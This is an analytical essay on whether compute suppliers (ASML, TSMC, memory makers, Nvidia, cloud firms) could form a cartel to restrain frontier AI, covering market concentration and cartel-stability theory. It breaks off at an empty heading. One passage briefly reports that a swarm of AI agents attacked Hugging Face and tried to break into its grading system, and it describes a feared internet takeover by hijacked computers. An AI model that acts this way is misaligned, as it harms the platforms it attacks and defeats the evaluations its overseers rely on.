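# Could a cartel of compute suppliers restrain frontier AI development?

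## What would it mean for compute suppliers to hold back frontier AI?

AI developers train their most capable models with very large amounts of processing capacity, called compute. Some firms design the specialised chips that provide it, others manufacture them, others make the fast memory that sits beside each chip, and cloud companies rent out the finished data centres. At several of these stages, only a handful of firms can do the work. If those firms sold less, or sold only on certain conditions, developers could not train models as large as the ones they plan. Suppliers that jointly set such a limit would be acting as a cartel, and it is an open question whether they could agree on one and keep to it.

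A modern AI model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. In training, the developer runs enormous quantities of text or other data through the network and adjusts the weights, over and over, until the outputs improve. A frontier training run is the training of a model at or near the highest capability of its time. Its size is the total number of arithmetic operations it takes, each of which counts as one FLOP. For language models a common rule of thumb is

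C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the total in FLOP, N the number of weights and D the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. Take an invented model with 100 billion weights and 10 trillion tokens. The formula gives 6 × 10^24 FLOP. One accelerator, a chip built for this kind of calculation, would need about 475 years to finish the job at a sustained 4 × 10^14 operations a second. Ten thousand of them working together would need about 17 days. Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs are the best-known accelerators, and developers usually pack them into one large data centre, because chips that exchange results over long distances lose time.

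### Why compute looks like a lever

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard account of compute as a means of control. It names data, algorithms and compute as the three technical inputs to AI, all of which require skilled people. Anyone who has a dataset, an algorithm or a finished model can share a copy and keep the original, but a chip is a physical object, and whoever has it keeps others from using it. From this, Sastry and colleagues argue that compute has four properties that make it a practical place to intervene.

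Compute is detectable because a large training run takes thousands of chips in a big data centre, which draws so much power that it is hard to hide. It is excludable, meaning that a seller or a government can keep a particular user from getting the chips. It is quantifiable because outsiders can measure, report and check how much processing capacity someone has. Its supply chain is concentrated, with a few firms dominating chip design, fabrication and the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits. Sastry and colleagues also describe that chain as highly inelastic, meaning that output responds slowly when demand or prices change.

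Sastry and colleagues had regulation in mind, but the same properties matter for a pact among sellers. Such a pact needs few enough parties to negotiate, a product they can count, a way to refuse a customer, and a way to notice when one of them cheats. On paper, accelerators do well on all four. The main weakness is that control over chips does not easily give sellers control over models. A firm that sells a chip outright does not thereby learn what the buyer runs on it, and the same hardware that trains a new model also serves the customers of an old one. Sastry and colleagues list better algorithms, dangerous specialised models that need little compute, and the incentive to evade controls among the limits of governing AI through compute.

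### Cartels, lone suppliers and government orders

A cartel is a group of independent sellers that agree to limit output, fix prices or divide customers. Usually each member gets a quota, the most it may produce or sell. Restricting supply raises the price, so the members as a group earn more than they would if they competed. The higher price also gives each member a reason to sell a little more than its quota while the others hold back. Economists call this defection, and much of the theory of cartels concerns how members deter it.

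An ordinary cartel cuts output to raise profits, and that alone might do little to restrain frontier AI development. If accelerators became scarcer and more expensive, university groups and small companies would probably drop out first, while the richest laboratories paid the higher price and carried on. A safety cap, a limit on compute set to reduce risk regardless of profit, would have to restrict the largest training runs in particular. Suppliers would therefore need to agree on who may buy or what buyers may do, as well as how much to sell.

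Suppliers "holding back" AI can mean quite different arrangements. For example, the three main makers of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory mounted next to an accelerator, could agree to cap their shipments to frontier laboratories. Such an agreement among competitors is a cartel in the proper sense, and it depends on each firm's confidence that the others will comply.

A dominant supplier might instead act alone. Nvidia could refuse orders above some size, or sell only to laboratories that accept outside inspection. It would not need its rivals to agree or have to check that they complied. But buyers it turned away could go to Google or another chip designer, and Nvidia alone would bear the lost revenue.

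Suppliers might also carry out a government's order, as has already happened. *U.S. should use Nvidia's powerful chips as a 'chokepoint' to force adoption* (Gordon, 2023) reports that in September 2022 Nvidia and its competitor AMD disclosed that the United States had barred them from selling their most advanced chips to Chinese companies. The two rivals stopped selling the same class of product to the same customers, as members of a cartel might. But the government set the limit and could punish a breach, so the arrangement did not depend on the firms trusting each other or having their own reasons to keep to it.

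### What people have proposed

The best-known proposal to make chip sales conditional on safety commitments is Mustafa Suleyman's. Suleyman co-founded DeepMind and in 2023 was running the start-up Inflection AI. That September he told the Financial Times that the United States should allow Nvidia's chips to be sold only to buyers who agree to use the technology ethically, as Reuters summarised it. At a minimum, they would have to accept the voluntary commitments that seven AI companies, including Inflection, had made at the White House in July 2023, which covered testing models before release, investing in cybersecurity and marking AI-generated content. Gordon quotes him calling Nvidia's products "an incredibly practical chokepoint" through which Washington could impose its terms on everyone else in the field. He also put the odds of legislation at "very low".

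Suleyman was asking for a government mandate. Nvidia would have enforced terms it had not chosen, without a pact with other chip makers. The commitments also set no limit on compute, so a laboratory that signed them could have bought as many chips as it could afford. He went somewhat further elsewhere. Axios' *AI pioneer Mustafa Suleyman* (2023) describes him as open to applying the thinking behind export controls domestically, to limit who develops the most powerful AI. A review of his book *The Coming Wave* in Issues in Science and Technology also describes him as wanting to slow development, perhaps with export controls, "at least for some period of time and in some areas".

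Other writers also start from the supply chain and conclude that governments would impose the restraint. The blog post *The EU could hold AI capabilities development hostage if they wanted to* traces the chain of dependence from Carl Zeiss in Germany, which makes the optics for advanced lithography machines, to ASML in the Netherlands, which builds the machines, to the chip manufacturer TSMC in Taiwan, and then to Nvidia. It argues that the EU could obstruct everyone downstream because Zeiss and ASML are both in the EU. The essay *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* also finds significant leverage in frontier AI's dependence on one very specific supply chain, but treats the feasibility of restraint across borders as one of the hard questions.

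Hardly anyone has written about a cartel of compute suppliers. Sastry and colleagues describe twelve illustrative mechanisms, from an international chip registry to physical limits on how many chips can be networked together. One is changing the overall pace of AI progress, but none is an agreement among producers to sell less. Their definition of "policymaker" includes decision-makers at AI companies and standard-setting bodies as well as governments, so the framework allows for private action, but nobody seems to have worked out how sellers would organise it. Most of the evidence on whether such a pact could last therefore has to come from other industries.

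### The calls to pace the frontier

In late July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support international work on the tools needed to "pace" automated AI development. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) uses the word to mean moderating when AI systems above a specified capability get built in a given jurisdiction.

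On 12 September, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He gave two reasons for changing his mind. First, AI systems had begun to do a growing share of the work of building their successors (recursive self-improvement), and progress had sped up sharply since about that summer. Second, he was alarmed that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and tried to break into the system that graded them. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm with the same faults might be able to take over the entire internet through a network of hijacked computers. Amodei thinks the pause that campaigners wanted in 2023 made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment, the work of making AI systems behave as intended, but that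 an extra year or two now would be very valuable.

The essay sets out three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators, such as the nonprofit METR, continuing access close to that of an employee, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments.
2. Frontier companies in democratic countries coordinate on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
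3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the evaluators immediately. Amodei was more guarded about coordination between companies, conceding that some useful forms of it are "legally challenging" and would need government support. AI laboratories buy compute, but they also compete to sell models, so a promise among them to improve those models more slowly itself looks much like a cartel agreement.

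The other laboratories answered the essay within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns the laboratory SpaceXAI, wrote "Dario is right." Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed on the need to pace the frontier, and Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, called the direction correct but said the details needed work. Altman also promised independent evaluators with employee-like access, according to *Dario Is Right* (Grech, 2026). Hostile reactions followed quickly. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared the laboratories to slow down without waiting for a law. If they did not, he said, the call was a bid for regulatory capture, meaning rules that protect the firms they are supposed to restrain. Two days after the essay, President Trump dismissed its premise as a "sick conspiracy".

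On 30 November the sequel, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), turned the idea into an outline for legislation. The essay has five principles, which Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, and Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*, describe in more detail:

1. Companies assess the risks each time they begin training a frontier model or start using one internally, and they disclose serious incidents.
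2. Government agencies or licensed third parties test frontier models, and the government can block a release, an internal deployment or a training run that poses an unacceptable risk.
3. Every frontier company admits embedded evaluators, on the model of the supervisors who work inside banks.
4. A "speed limit" guards against full recursive self-improvement, for example through a waiting period before a much more capable model may help to build the next one.
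5. The law moderates the pace of the industry as a whole, with capability thresholds beyond which a company may not train or deploy a model unless its safety and security have kept up.

Anthropic adopted its own 14-day waiting period. The Straits Times, in *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself* (2026), compared this with the 60 to 90 days that Amodei recommends and attributed the gap to commercial pressure. The company also postponed the initial training of its next model from November to January at the earliest. That is a significant delay in a field where, according to Parekh's account of Amodei's views, the leading American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart. Even so, Amodei does not expect voluntary restraint to be enough. Stanton quotes him as writing that "all it takes is the defection of one company" to endanger the public,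 and cartel economists also worry about defection.

The plan is still far from winning political support. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports little enthusiasm for it outside Anthropic, and Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complains that nobody yet knows what pacing would mean in practice. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, give one of the more concrete answers. They want laboratories to disclose how they divide their compute, independent auditors to verify the figures, and a cap on the share that goes to making models more capable. In their worked example, that share falls from 64% to 19%, while the share for serving customers rises from 19% to 51%. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay a runaway acceleration of AI progress by a year. Laboratories could still buy as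 many chips as before under this scheme.

All these are limits on the buyers of compute, and most of the people calling for them are buyers too. Some companies are both buyers and suppliers. Google and Microsoft design accelerators and rent out cloud capacity, and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, also backed the September call, according to Parekh. The part of Amodei's programme that involves suppliers concerns China. He wants stronger export controls on chips and chip-making equipment, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, identifies three bills on the subject that he supports. None of the three steps or five principles involves chip makers agreeing to sell less to American laboratories, and the head of Nvidia, Jensen Huang, dissented from the September call altogether.

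## How few suppliers does frontier AI depend on?

The chain from ASML through TSMC to Nvidia also includes the firms that make the memory TSMC packages with each chip, the cloud companies that install the finished accelerators, and the power companies that supply the electricity. A limit has to hold at only one of these steps, because a laboratory needs all of them. One company could impose it alone at some steps, but at others several rivals would have to form a cartel.

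### Measuring concentration

Economists usually measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squares of the firms' percentage market shares:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + ... + sₙ²

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index measures market concentration by adding up the squares of firms' percentage market shares. A monopoly scores 100², or 10,000, while ten equal firms score 1,000. American competition agencies treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated. Dividing 10,000 by a market's score gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score.

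High-bandwidth memory (HBM) makes an easy example, because it has only three main sellers. Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026) gives SK Hynix 50% of the market in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung 33% and Micron 18%. (Rounding brings the total to 101%.) The index is therefore

50² + 33² + 18² = 2,500 + 1,089 + 324 = 3,913

or about 3,900, the score of a market with 2.6 equal firms. A year earlier the shares were 64%, 15% and 21%, which gives 4,762.

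Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, uses 2025 market data to score most of the AI supply chain on this scale and finds that concentration rises towards the start of the chain. Cloud services score 1,410, advanced packaging 8,100 and the most advanced lithography machines about 10,000. For accelerators, Akimitsu gives only the leading firm's share, which is 86%. That firm is evidently Nvidia. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia’s rivals, from AMD to Google* (2026) puts Nvidia lower, at about 60% of AI computing power, probably because that figure includes chips Google and Amazon have built for themselves. A 60% share alone contributes 3,600 to the index. The other 40% adds almost nothing if many small firms divide it and 1,600 if one firm holds it all, so the index for accelerators lies between 3,600 and 5,200. With Nvidia at 86%, it would be at least 7,396.

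The index does not measure how many firms would have to refuse to sell chips before a limit took effect. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, the five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million AI chips by late 2025, while a frontier project needs tens to hundreds of thousands. A project with 200,000 chips would use about 1% of that total. Suppliers with a few per cent of the market could therefore equip a frontier laboratory even if all the others refused to sell to it. A blocking group has to be large enough that the remaining suppliers could not equip one.

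| Step | Largest share | HHI | Smallest blocking group | Source of the share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced lithography machines | ASML, 100% | about 10,000 | ASML | Akimitsu |
| Advanced chip fabrication | TSMC, about 90% | at least 8,100 | TSMC at first; later also Samsung and Intel | Epoch AI |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC, 90% | 8,100 | TSMC at first; later also Samsung and Intel | Akimitsu |
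| HBM | SK Hynix, 50% | about 3,900 | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron | Counterpoint Research |
| Accelerators | Nvidia, about 60% | 3,600 to 5,200 | Nvidia, Google (with Broadcom), Amazon and AMD | Hindustan Times |
| Cloud capacity | top three firms, 63% | 1,410 | the five largest owners of AI chips, SpaceX, CoreWeave and others | Akimitsu |
| Electricity | no dominant firm | none | no practical group | Akimitsu |

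Refusing to sell is also much more powerful than raising the price. If an input makes up a share θ of a product's cost, a 1% rise in the input's price adds about θ% to that cost, as Akimitsu explains. If lithography accounted for 5% of the cost of an accelerator (an invented figure), a 20% rise in the price of lithography would add only 1% to the accelerator's cost. But if the chipmaker could not get lithography machines, it could not make the accelerator at all.

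### ASML and TSMC

ASML is the only company that makes the extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines chipmakers need for the latest generations of chips. *Competition in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (Jackson and Hogg, 2025), a background note for the OECD's competition committee, reports that Nikon and Canon, the other two major lithography firms, have no working EUV technology. ASML delivered its first prototypes in 2006, and chipmakers began mass production with EUV in about 2018. A newcomer would probably also need more than ten years. It would have to find its own source of optics too, and ASML owns 24.9% of the Carl Zeiss subsidiary that makes them.

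If ASML stopped selling machines, the effect would be slow. Chipmakers would keep the machines they have, TSMC could move some of its production from phone chips to accelerators, and newer designs would still get more computation out of each piece of silicon. ASML could speed up the effect by refusing to service the machines it has sold, but that would also harm makers of phones and cars. Because ASML does not choose which chips its customers make, restraining frontier AI in particular would require it to attach conditions to its sales and rely on TSMC to apply them.

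TSMC is better placed because it knows whose designs it is making and how many, though not always which lab will get the chips. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC has 85% to 95% of the world's capacity for chips of the 5-nanometre generation and newer, the kind that leading accelerators use. Jackson and Hogg report that the company's leadership said in 2024 that 99% of the world's AI accelerators use TSMC technology.

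The gap between those two figures matters for a blockade because other companies, chiefly Samsung and Intel, can also make advanced chips, though they rarely make accelerators. On Epoch AI's central estimates, they produced about 110,000 advanced wafers (the silicon discs cut into chips) in the last quarter of 2025. One wafer yields dozens of accelerator chips, so even with two chips in each accelerator, that would in theory be enough for more than a million accelerators a quarter.

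Samsung and Intel could not quickly take over Nvidia's orders from TSMC. Their existing customers already want their wafers, and engineers prepare each chip design with software and development kits specific to one factory's process. Moving a complex accelerator to another manufacturer would probably take a year or two. During that time, TSMC could block frontier AI by itself. To restrain it for longer, TSMC would need Samsung and Intel to restrict supply too.

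Advanced chip factories are among the most expensive production sites in the world and take years to build. TSMC announced its first Arizona factory in May 2020 and began volume production there in late 2024, even though it already knew how to make the chips. A new manufacturer would need longer because it would also have to learn how to make them.

Packaging gives TSMC a second means of control. Leading accelerators use its CoWoS process, which places the processor and memory side by side on a thin layer of silicon with very dense wiring. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* explains that conventional packaging cannot fit enough connections between the two. CoWoS was the main bottleneck in AI chip production in late 2024 and early 2025, and Epoch AI describes the capacity as "essentially controlled by TSMC".

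TSMC has shown that a company with the know-how can expand advanced packaging quickly. Its CoWoS capacity grew from 13,000–16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to 65,000–75,000 two years later, and Epoch AI expects 90,000–110,000 by the end of 2026. Samsung and Intel have also developed advanced packaging. If TSMC turned customers away, both companies would have a strong incentive to attempt a similar expansion, and they might complete it in two or three years.

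### High-bandwidth memory

HBM is the one step where a small cartel in the ordinary sense could work, but all three sellers would have to join. All three took part in a price-fixing cartel in ordinary memory chips around 2000. If SK Hynix and Samsung refused to supply a frontier laboratory, Micron could still keep it going with its 18% share of the memory. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026. Even if those had been the only accelerators in the world, Micron's share would have equipped about 144,000 that quarter. The true number is far higher, since Nvidia ships more computing power than Google does.

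The ranking of the three firms is also changing quickly. Samsung's share rose from 15% to 33% in a year. *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석* (Kwon, 2026) reports an estimate by the investment bank Bernstein that Samsung overtook SK Hynix in the third quarter of 2026, with HBM revenue of $8.7 billion against $7.6 billion. Bernstein derived the estimate from Korean export statistics, so it may be inaccurate. But if the firms had set quotas based on their mid-2025 shares, Samsung would now be under pressure to give up more than half of its HBM business.

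HBM is hard to make, even for the market leader, SK Hynix. Problems with the data signals in its newest generation, HBM4, delayed customers' approval and pushed mass production back to the third quarter, according to an analysis by the market researcher TrendForce that Kwon describes. A newcomer would have to master ordinary memory chips, learn to stack them, and then pass the same customer tests, which would probably take several years. The Chinese company CXMT has gone furthest. Counterpoint Research finds that CXMT's share of the wider memory market grew from 4% to 10% in a year, though CXMT does not appear among the HBM suppliers.

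### Accelerators

Nvidia looks like the obvious company to restrain AI development, and Suleyman's "chokepoint" proposal relied on it. Jackson and Hogg put Nvidia's share of the GPUs used for AI at over 80%. They also describe CUDA, Nvidia's software for its chips, as effectively the industry standard. Developers are reluctant to switch to other chips because they often have to rework their programs.

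Yet Nvidia is less able to block frontier AI than TSMC is. Google trains and runs its own models on TPUs, and Epoch AI found that Google held more AI compute than any other company at the end of 2025, mainly because of those chips. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped 800,000 TPUs with the combined computing power of about 2 million Nvidia H100s (a 2022 chip that Epoch AI uses as a standard unit), twice the computing power of the previous quarter's shipments. Amazon makes its own Trainium chips, and AMD has agreed to supply OpenAI. Any of these companies could probably equip a frontier laboratory, so Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD would all have to join a pact.

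Broadcom would also have to cooperate, or at least not work around the agreement. It plays a large part in Google's chips, and CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* reports that it has also begun shipping OpenAI's first-generation chip. Chip designers also share other suppliers. For example, three firms hold 74% of the market for chip-design software, to which Akimitsu gives a concentration score of 2,030.

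How long a new chip designer would need depends a good deal on who it is. Chip design takes thousands of engineers, years of research and hundreds of millions of dollars, and Jackson and Hogg note that no specialist start-up has yet won a significant share of the market. A rich technology company can move faster, especially if it is the first to use its own chips. Google designed and deployed its first TPU in about 15 months. That chip, which entered service in 2015, could only run trained models. A version that could also train them followed in 2017.

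But every new chip designer needs the same suppliers for fabrication, packaging and HBM. If TSMC refused to make more than an agreed number of accelerators, the number of designers would not matter. If Nvidia and its rivals agreed on a limit but TSMC kept selling to anyone, a laboratory with enough money could get around the limit by commissioning its own chip.

### Cloud capacity

The three largest cloud companies, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, hold 63% of the cloud infrastructure market. That market includes a lot of ordinary business computing, so ownership of AI chips is a better guide to who could train a frontier model. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

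The remaining 29% is still far more than a frontier training run needs. It includes the data centres of SpaceX and of companies that rent out little besides AI compute, such as CoreWeave, Crusoe, Nebius and Lambda. A blocking group would have to include the five giants and probably about as many smaller firms. Anyone who can get chips and power could also enter the market quickly. Musk's laboratory xAI, now part of SpaceX, says it took 122 days to build a data centre with 100,000 Nvidia GPUs in Memphis in 2024.

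Unlike firms further up the chain, cloud companies could cut off access to chips already in use. If a chip maker stops selling, the accelerators it has already sold stay in service. A cloud company keeps its machines and rents out time on them, so it could refuse a training run immediately if its contracts allowed. This could badly disrupt a laboratory that depends on one provider. It would be less of a problem for laboratories that rent from several, and no problem for Google, which owns its data centres.

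### Do energy firms belong in the scheme?

Scarce electricity is an obstacle to building data centres, but it does not give electricity sellers control over frontier AI. According to studies that Akimitsu cites, a typical new power plant in the United States now waits about five years for permission to connect to the grid, up from less than two in 2008, and new transmission lines can take four to eight years to build.

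A single frontier training run on 200,000 accelerators would use less than one thousandth of the electricity generated in the United States. Each accelerator draws around 1,000 watts, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* estimates that cooling and other equipment roughly double the total, so the run would need about 400 megawatts. The United States generated 4,430 terawatt-hours in 2025, an average of about 506,000 megawatts. A laboratory would run out of power suppliers only if almost every power company in the country refused to sell to it.

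Most American utilities could not lawfully refuse to supply AI laboratories. A utility typically has a monopoly in its territory, and in return it must serve every customer there who meets its published terms, at rates that regulators approve. It may delay a connection because its lines are full, or ask a large customer to pay for new equipment, but it cannot normally turn away a data centre because of what its computers are used for. AEP Ohio, for example, stopped accepting new data centres in central Ohio in 2023 because it was short of transmission capacity. State regulators resolved this in 2025 with a tariff that requires large data centres to pay for at least 85% of the power they reserve, even if they use less. The tariff makes it more expensive to reserve too much power, but laboratories that can pay can still get the power they need.

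Independent generators are freer to choose their customers, but there are many of them. The best candidates for an energy cartel are probably the makers of large gas turbines, because three companies (GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries) build most of these turbines. By 2025 buyers were already waiting several years for delivery, and a newcomer would need years to develop a competitive machine and win the trust of power companies. A boycott by the three would slow construction of new gas plants.

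A boycott by turbine makers would be a poor way to restrain AI, though. They sell mostly to power companies, whose electricity goes to homes and factories as well as data centres, and a laboratory could outbid other users for power from existing plants. It could also use smaller turbines, engines, or solar panels with batteries. xAI used mobile gas turbines in Memphis while it waited for a larger grid connection. The boycott would work only if it caused a general electricity shortage, and AI laboratories are among the customers best able to pay the higher prices that a shortage would bring.

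Energy firms therefore do not belong in a cartel to limit frontier training, which has to consist of firms whose products are harder to replace. Utilities might still provide useful information, since they know which sites draw hundreds of megawatts.

### Suppliers with a stake in the laboratories

Many of these suppliers have a stake in frontier AI themselves. If Google joined a pact to sell fewer TPUs, it could use the unsold chips to train larger Gemini models, while its competitors would have fewer chips. Google would therefore benefit from a pact that limited only sales, so its quota would also have to cover the chips it uses itself.

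Google's competitors depend on it as well. Anthropic has arranged to use about 3.5 gigawatts of TPU capacity from 2027, with Broadcom supplying the infrastructure, according to City AM's *Broadcom tightens grip on AI infrastructure with Anthropic, Google deal*. At about 2,000 watts per accelerator, including cooling and other overhead, that is enough to power about 1.75 million accelerators. If Google cut Anthropic off and cited safety, Anthropic might reasonably question whether that was the real reason.

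SpaceX is in a similar position. In April 2026 it agreed to supply Anthropic with compute in a $45 billion deal, while its own laboratory, SpaceXAI, competes with Anthropic. Jing, who worked on the Federal Trade Commission's inquiry into the AI industry, points out that a compute provider can learn when a customer trains its models and how heavily it uses the provider's machines, and can gain leverage by degrading the service or changing the price. Jing also sees the opposite danger, that SpaceX will compete less hard because it earns so much from Anthropic's success. Either way, it would be hard to tell whether SpaceX had capped compute for safety or for commercial reasons.

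Nvidia does not sell a leading frontier model, but it owns stakes in OpenAI and CoreWeave and has invested in xAI. Jing worries that Nvidia might favour those companies when chips are scarce, but acknowledges that no public evidence suggests it has. Jackson and Hogg report that, through to 2032, Nvidia must also buy any capacity CoreWeave cannot sell. If a limit on training left CoreWeave with idle machines, Nvidia would have to pay for them.

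Other suppliers have financial ties to laboratories. Amazon invested a further $4 billion in Anthropic in November 2024, when Anthropic named Amazon's cloud service as its primary training partner. According to Jing, the Federal Trade Commission found that Amazon's investment in Anthropic and Microsoft's in OpenAI in effect committed the laboratories to spending money on the investor's cloud. Broadcom has partnered with the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone to enable more than 20 gigawatts of compute for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2028, and CRN reports that the first $35 billion closed in June. If one of these suppliers restricted compute, it would limit the growth of customers whose expansion it has helped to finance.

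Suppliers near the start of the chain have looser ties to AI developers. ASML has a stake in the French developer Mistral, which is not one of the leading laboratories. TSMC has no frontier model to protect, and it could restrain every major Western chip designer at once, so it would be the most credible company to impose a limit alone. But the customers it would have to restrict, Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD, also have the most money to spend on helping Samsung or Intel replace it.

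## What makes a cartel hold together or break?

Except where one company such as TSMC could act alone, a limit on compute would depend on several rivals keeping to their quotas. Whether a firm does so depends largely on whether cheating would bring it more profit than it would lose once the others responded.

### The basic condition

Suppose firms choose their outputs once per period, say once a year, and expect to keep doing so indefinitely. While everyone respects the quotas, each firm earns C per period. A firm that defects earns a larger profit, D, for one period. Then the others find out, the cartel collapses, and the firm earns only the ordinary competitive profit, N, in each period from then on. *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames* (Friedman, 1971) introduced this threat of a permanent return to competition.

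The discount factor, δ, is the weight between 0 and 1 that a firm gives to next period's profit relative to this period's. At an interest rate of r it equals 1/(1 + r), so a rate of 10% gives about 0.91. Keeping the quota forever is worth

C + δC + δ²C + ... = C/(1 − δ)

and defecting is worth

D + δN + δ²N + ... = D + δN/(1 − δ)

The firm has no reason to defect if C/(1 − δ) is at least as large as D + δN/(1 − δ). Multiplying both by (1 − δ) and rearranging gives

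δ ≥ (D − C)/(D − N)

The top of the fraction is what a firm gains by cheating for one period, and the bottom is how far its profit falls when the cartel collapses.

### Four equal firms

Suppose four firms make identical goods at a cost of 20 per unit and sell them at a price of 100 − Q, where Q is their total output. Their combined profit is highest when Q is 40. The price is then 60, so they earn 40 on each unit and 1,600 in all. With equal quotas, each firm produces 10 units and earns 400, so C is 400.

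If one firm defects while the other three keep producing 30 units between them, it can sell q units at a price of 70 − q. Its profit is (50 − q) × q, which is largest when q is 25. The price drops to 45, the defector earns 625, and each of the loyal firms earns 250. Without a cartel, each firm would produce whatever suited it best given the others' output. That leads to 16 units each, a price of 36 and a profit of 256. The threshold is therefore

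(625 − 400)/(625 − 256) = 225/369 ≈ 0.61

A discount factor of 0.61 corresponds to an interest rate of 64% per period, and few healthy companies are that impatient over a year. But a period in this model is the time a defector has before the others react. A firm with an annual discount factor of 0.9 would gain from cheating only if the others took nearly five years to react. At 0.7, about 17 months would be enough.

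The threshold rises with the number of firms, because each has a smaller share of the cartel's profit to protect and more rivals to take customers from. With a straight-line demand curve and n identical firms that each choose how much to produce, the threshold is (n + 1)²/(n² + 6n + 1), regardless of cost or market size. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Application*, a chapter of lecture notes on implicit cartels, plots this threshold for up to 100 firms and shows that it approaches 1.

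Price competition is harsher because a firm that slightly undercuts the rest can take the whole market for a while. For that case, *The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2003) derives a threshold of 1 − 1/n for n firms.

| Number of firms | Threshold when firms choose output | Threshold when firms choose price |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 0.61 | 0.75 |
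| 10 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| 20 | 0.85 | 0.95 |

Harsher punishments can hold a cartel together even when its members place less value on future profits. MIT OpenCourseWare describes a "carrot and stick" strategy, in which members answer any defection with one period of very high output and then return to their quotas. In the four-firm example, each firm could produce 22 units for a year, which would lower the price to 12 and make each firm lose 176. If a firm refused to take part, the punishment would be repeated for another year. With this threat, the quotas hold at any discount factor above about 0.39. But total output during the punishment would be 88 units instead of 40, so a cartel that capped compute for safety would respond to a breach by releasing more than twice the agreed amount.

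Meeting the condition makes a cartel possible, but Ivaldi and colleagues stress that theory is little help in predicting whether the firms in a particular industry will manage to coordinate. Often they seem not to. *Business Cycles and Oligopoly Supergames*, a study of American manufacturing, finds that profit margins in concentrated industries with standard products are closer to the competitive outcome (N in the example) than to the monopoly one.

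### When members cannot see who is cheating

In the example a defection is obvious, because the price falls by a quarter. Real sellers can often give discounts in private. Stigler (1964), in *A Theory of Oligopoly*, argued that policing a cartel is therefore a problem of information. If a rival has a probability p of hearing about any one secret discount, its chance of hearing about at least one of n discounts is

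1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose each secret discount has only a 1% chance of being exposed. A seller that gives discounts to five customers then has about a 5% chance of being caught. With 100 customers the chance is 63%, and with 1,000 exposure is almost certain. Stigler concluded that a cartel's price will often hold for small buyers even when its members are secretly undercutting it for large ones. This is a problem for a compute cartel, because a handful of laboratories and cloud companies place most of the big orders.

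Rivals can also watch for customers switching supplier, though some always do. Stigler calculated how much business a price-cutter could win before the switching looked suspicious. With four sellers, 20 buyers and a 95% chance that a buyer stays with its usual supplier, the price-cutter could take extra business worth about 11% of its average sales from each rival. With 400 buyers, it could take only about 2%.

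Stigler's preferred remedy was to fix each firm's market share, inspect everyone's output and redistribute the gains of any firm that sold more than its share. Assigning each customer to a single seller works almost as well. Both methods leave evidence that a competition authority can easily find.

Later evidence on large customers is mixed. Levenstein and Suslow (2006), in *What Determines Cartel Success?*, review the empirical work and find only one direct statistical test. In that test, by Andrew Dick, American export cartels broke up sooner if they sold to larger buyers. But the citric acid cartel of the 1990s sold to Coca-Cola and Procter & Gamble, and neither seems to have tried to break it up. Large buyers may tolerate a cartel if the product is a small part of their costs, or if they get better terms than their smaller competitors. Other buyers have resisted. Rayon buyers spread rumours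 that cartel members were cheating, hoping to provoke them into it, and some customers of the bromine and potash cartels tried to produce the materials themselves. AI developers have begun to do something similar by commissioning their own chips.

Weak demand can also look like cheating. In the four-firm example, a slump that cut the price by a quarter would bring it to 45, the same price a defection would cause. Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, describe how a cartel might cope. Its members agree on a trigger price, and whenever the price drops below it, they all return to competitive output for a fixed time before resuming their quotas. A firm that overproduces earns more today but makes such a price war more likely, so no firm cheats if the trigger price and the length of the war are set correctly.

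The price wars still happen whenever demand is weak enough, even though every member can work out that the others haven't cheated. Members have to go through with the war because cheating would be profitable if low prices had no consequences. If a two-year war followed every five good years, average profit in the example would fall from 400 to about 359. A cartel with accurate and current figures on each member's sales would not need such wars, so a compute cartel would have a strong reason to count shipments instead of watching prices.

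### Booms, slumps and growth

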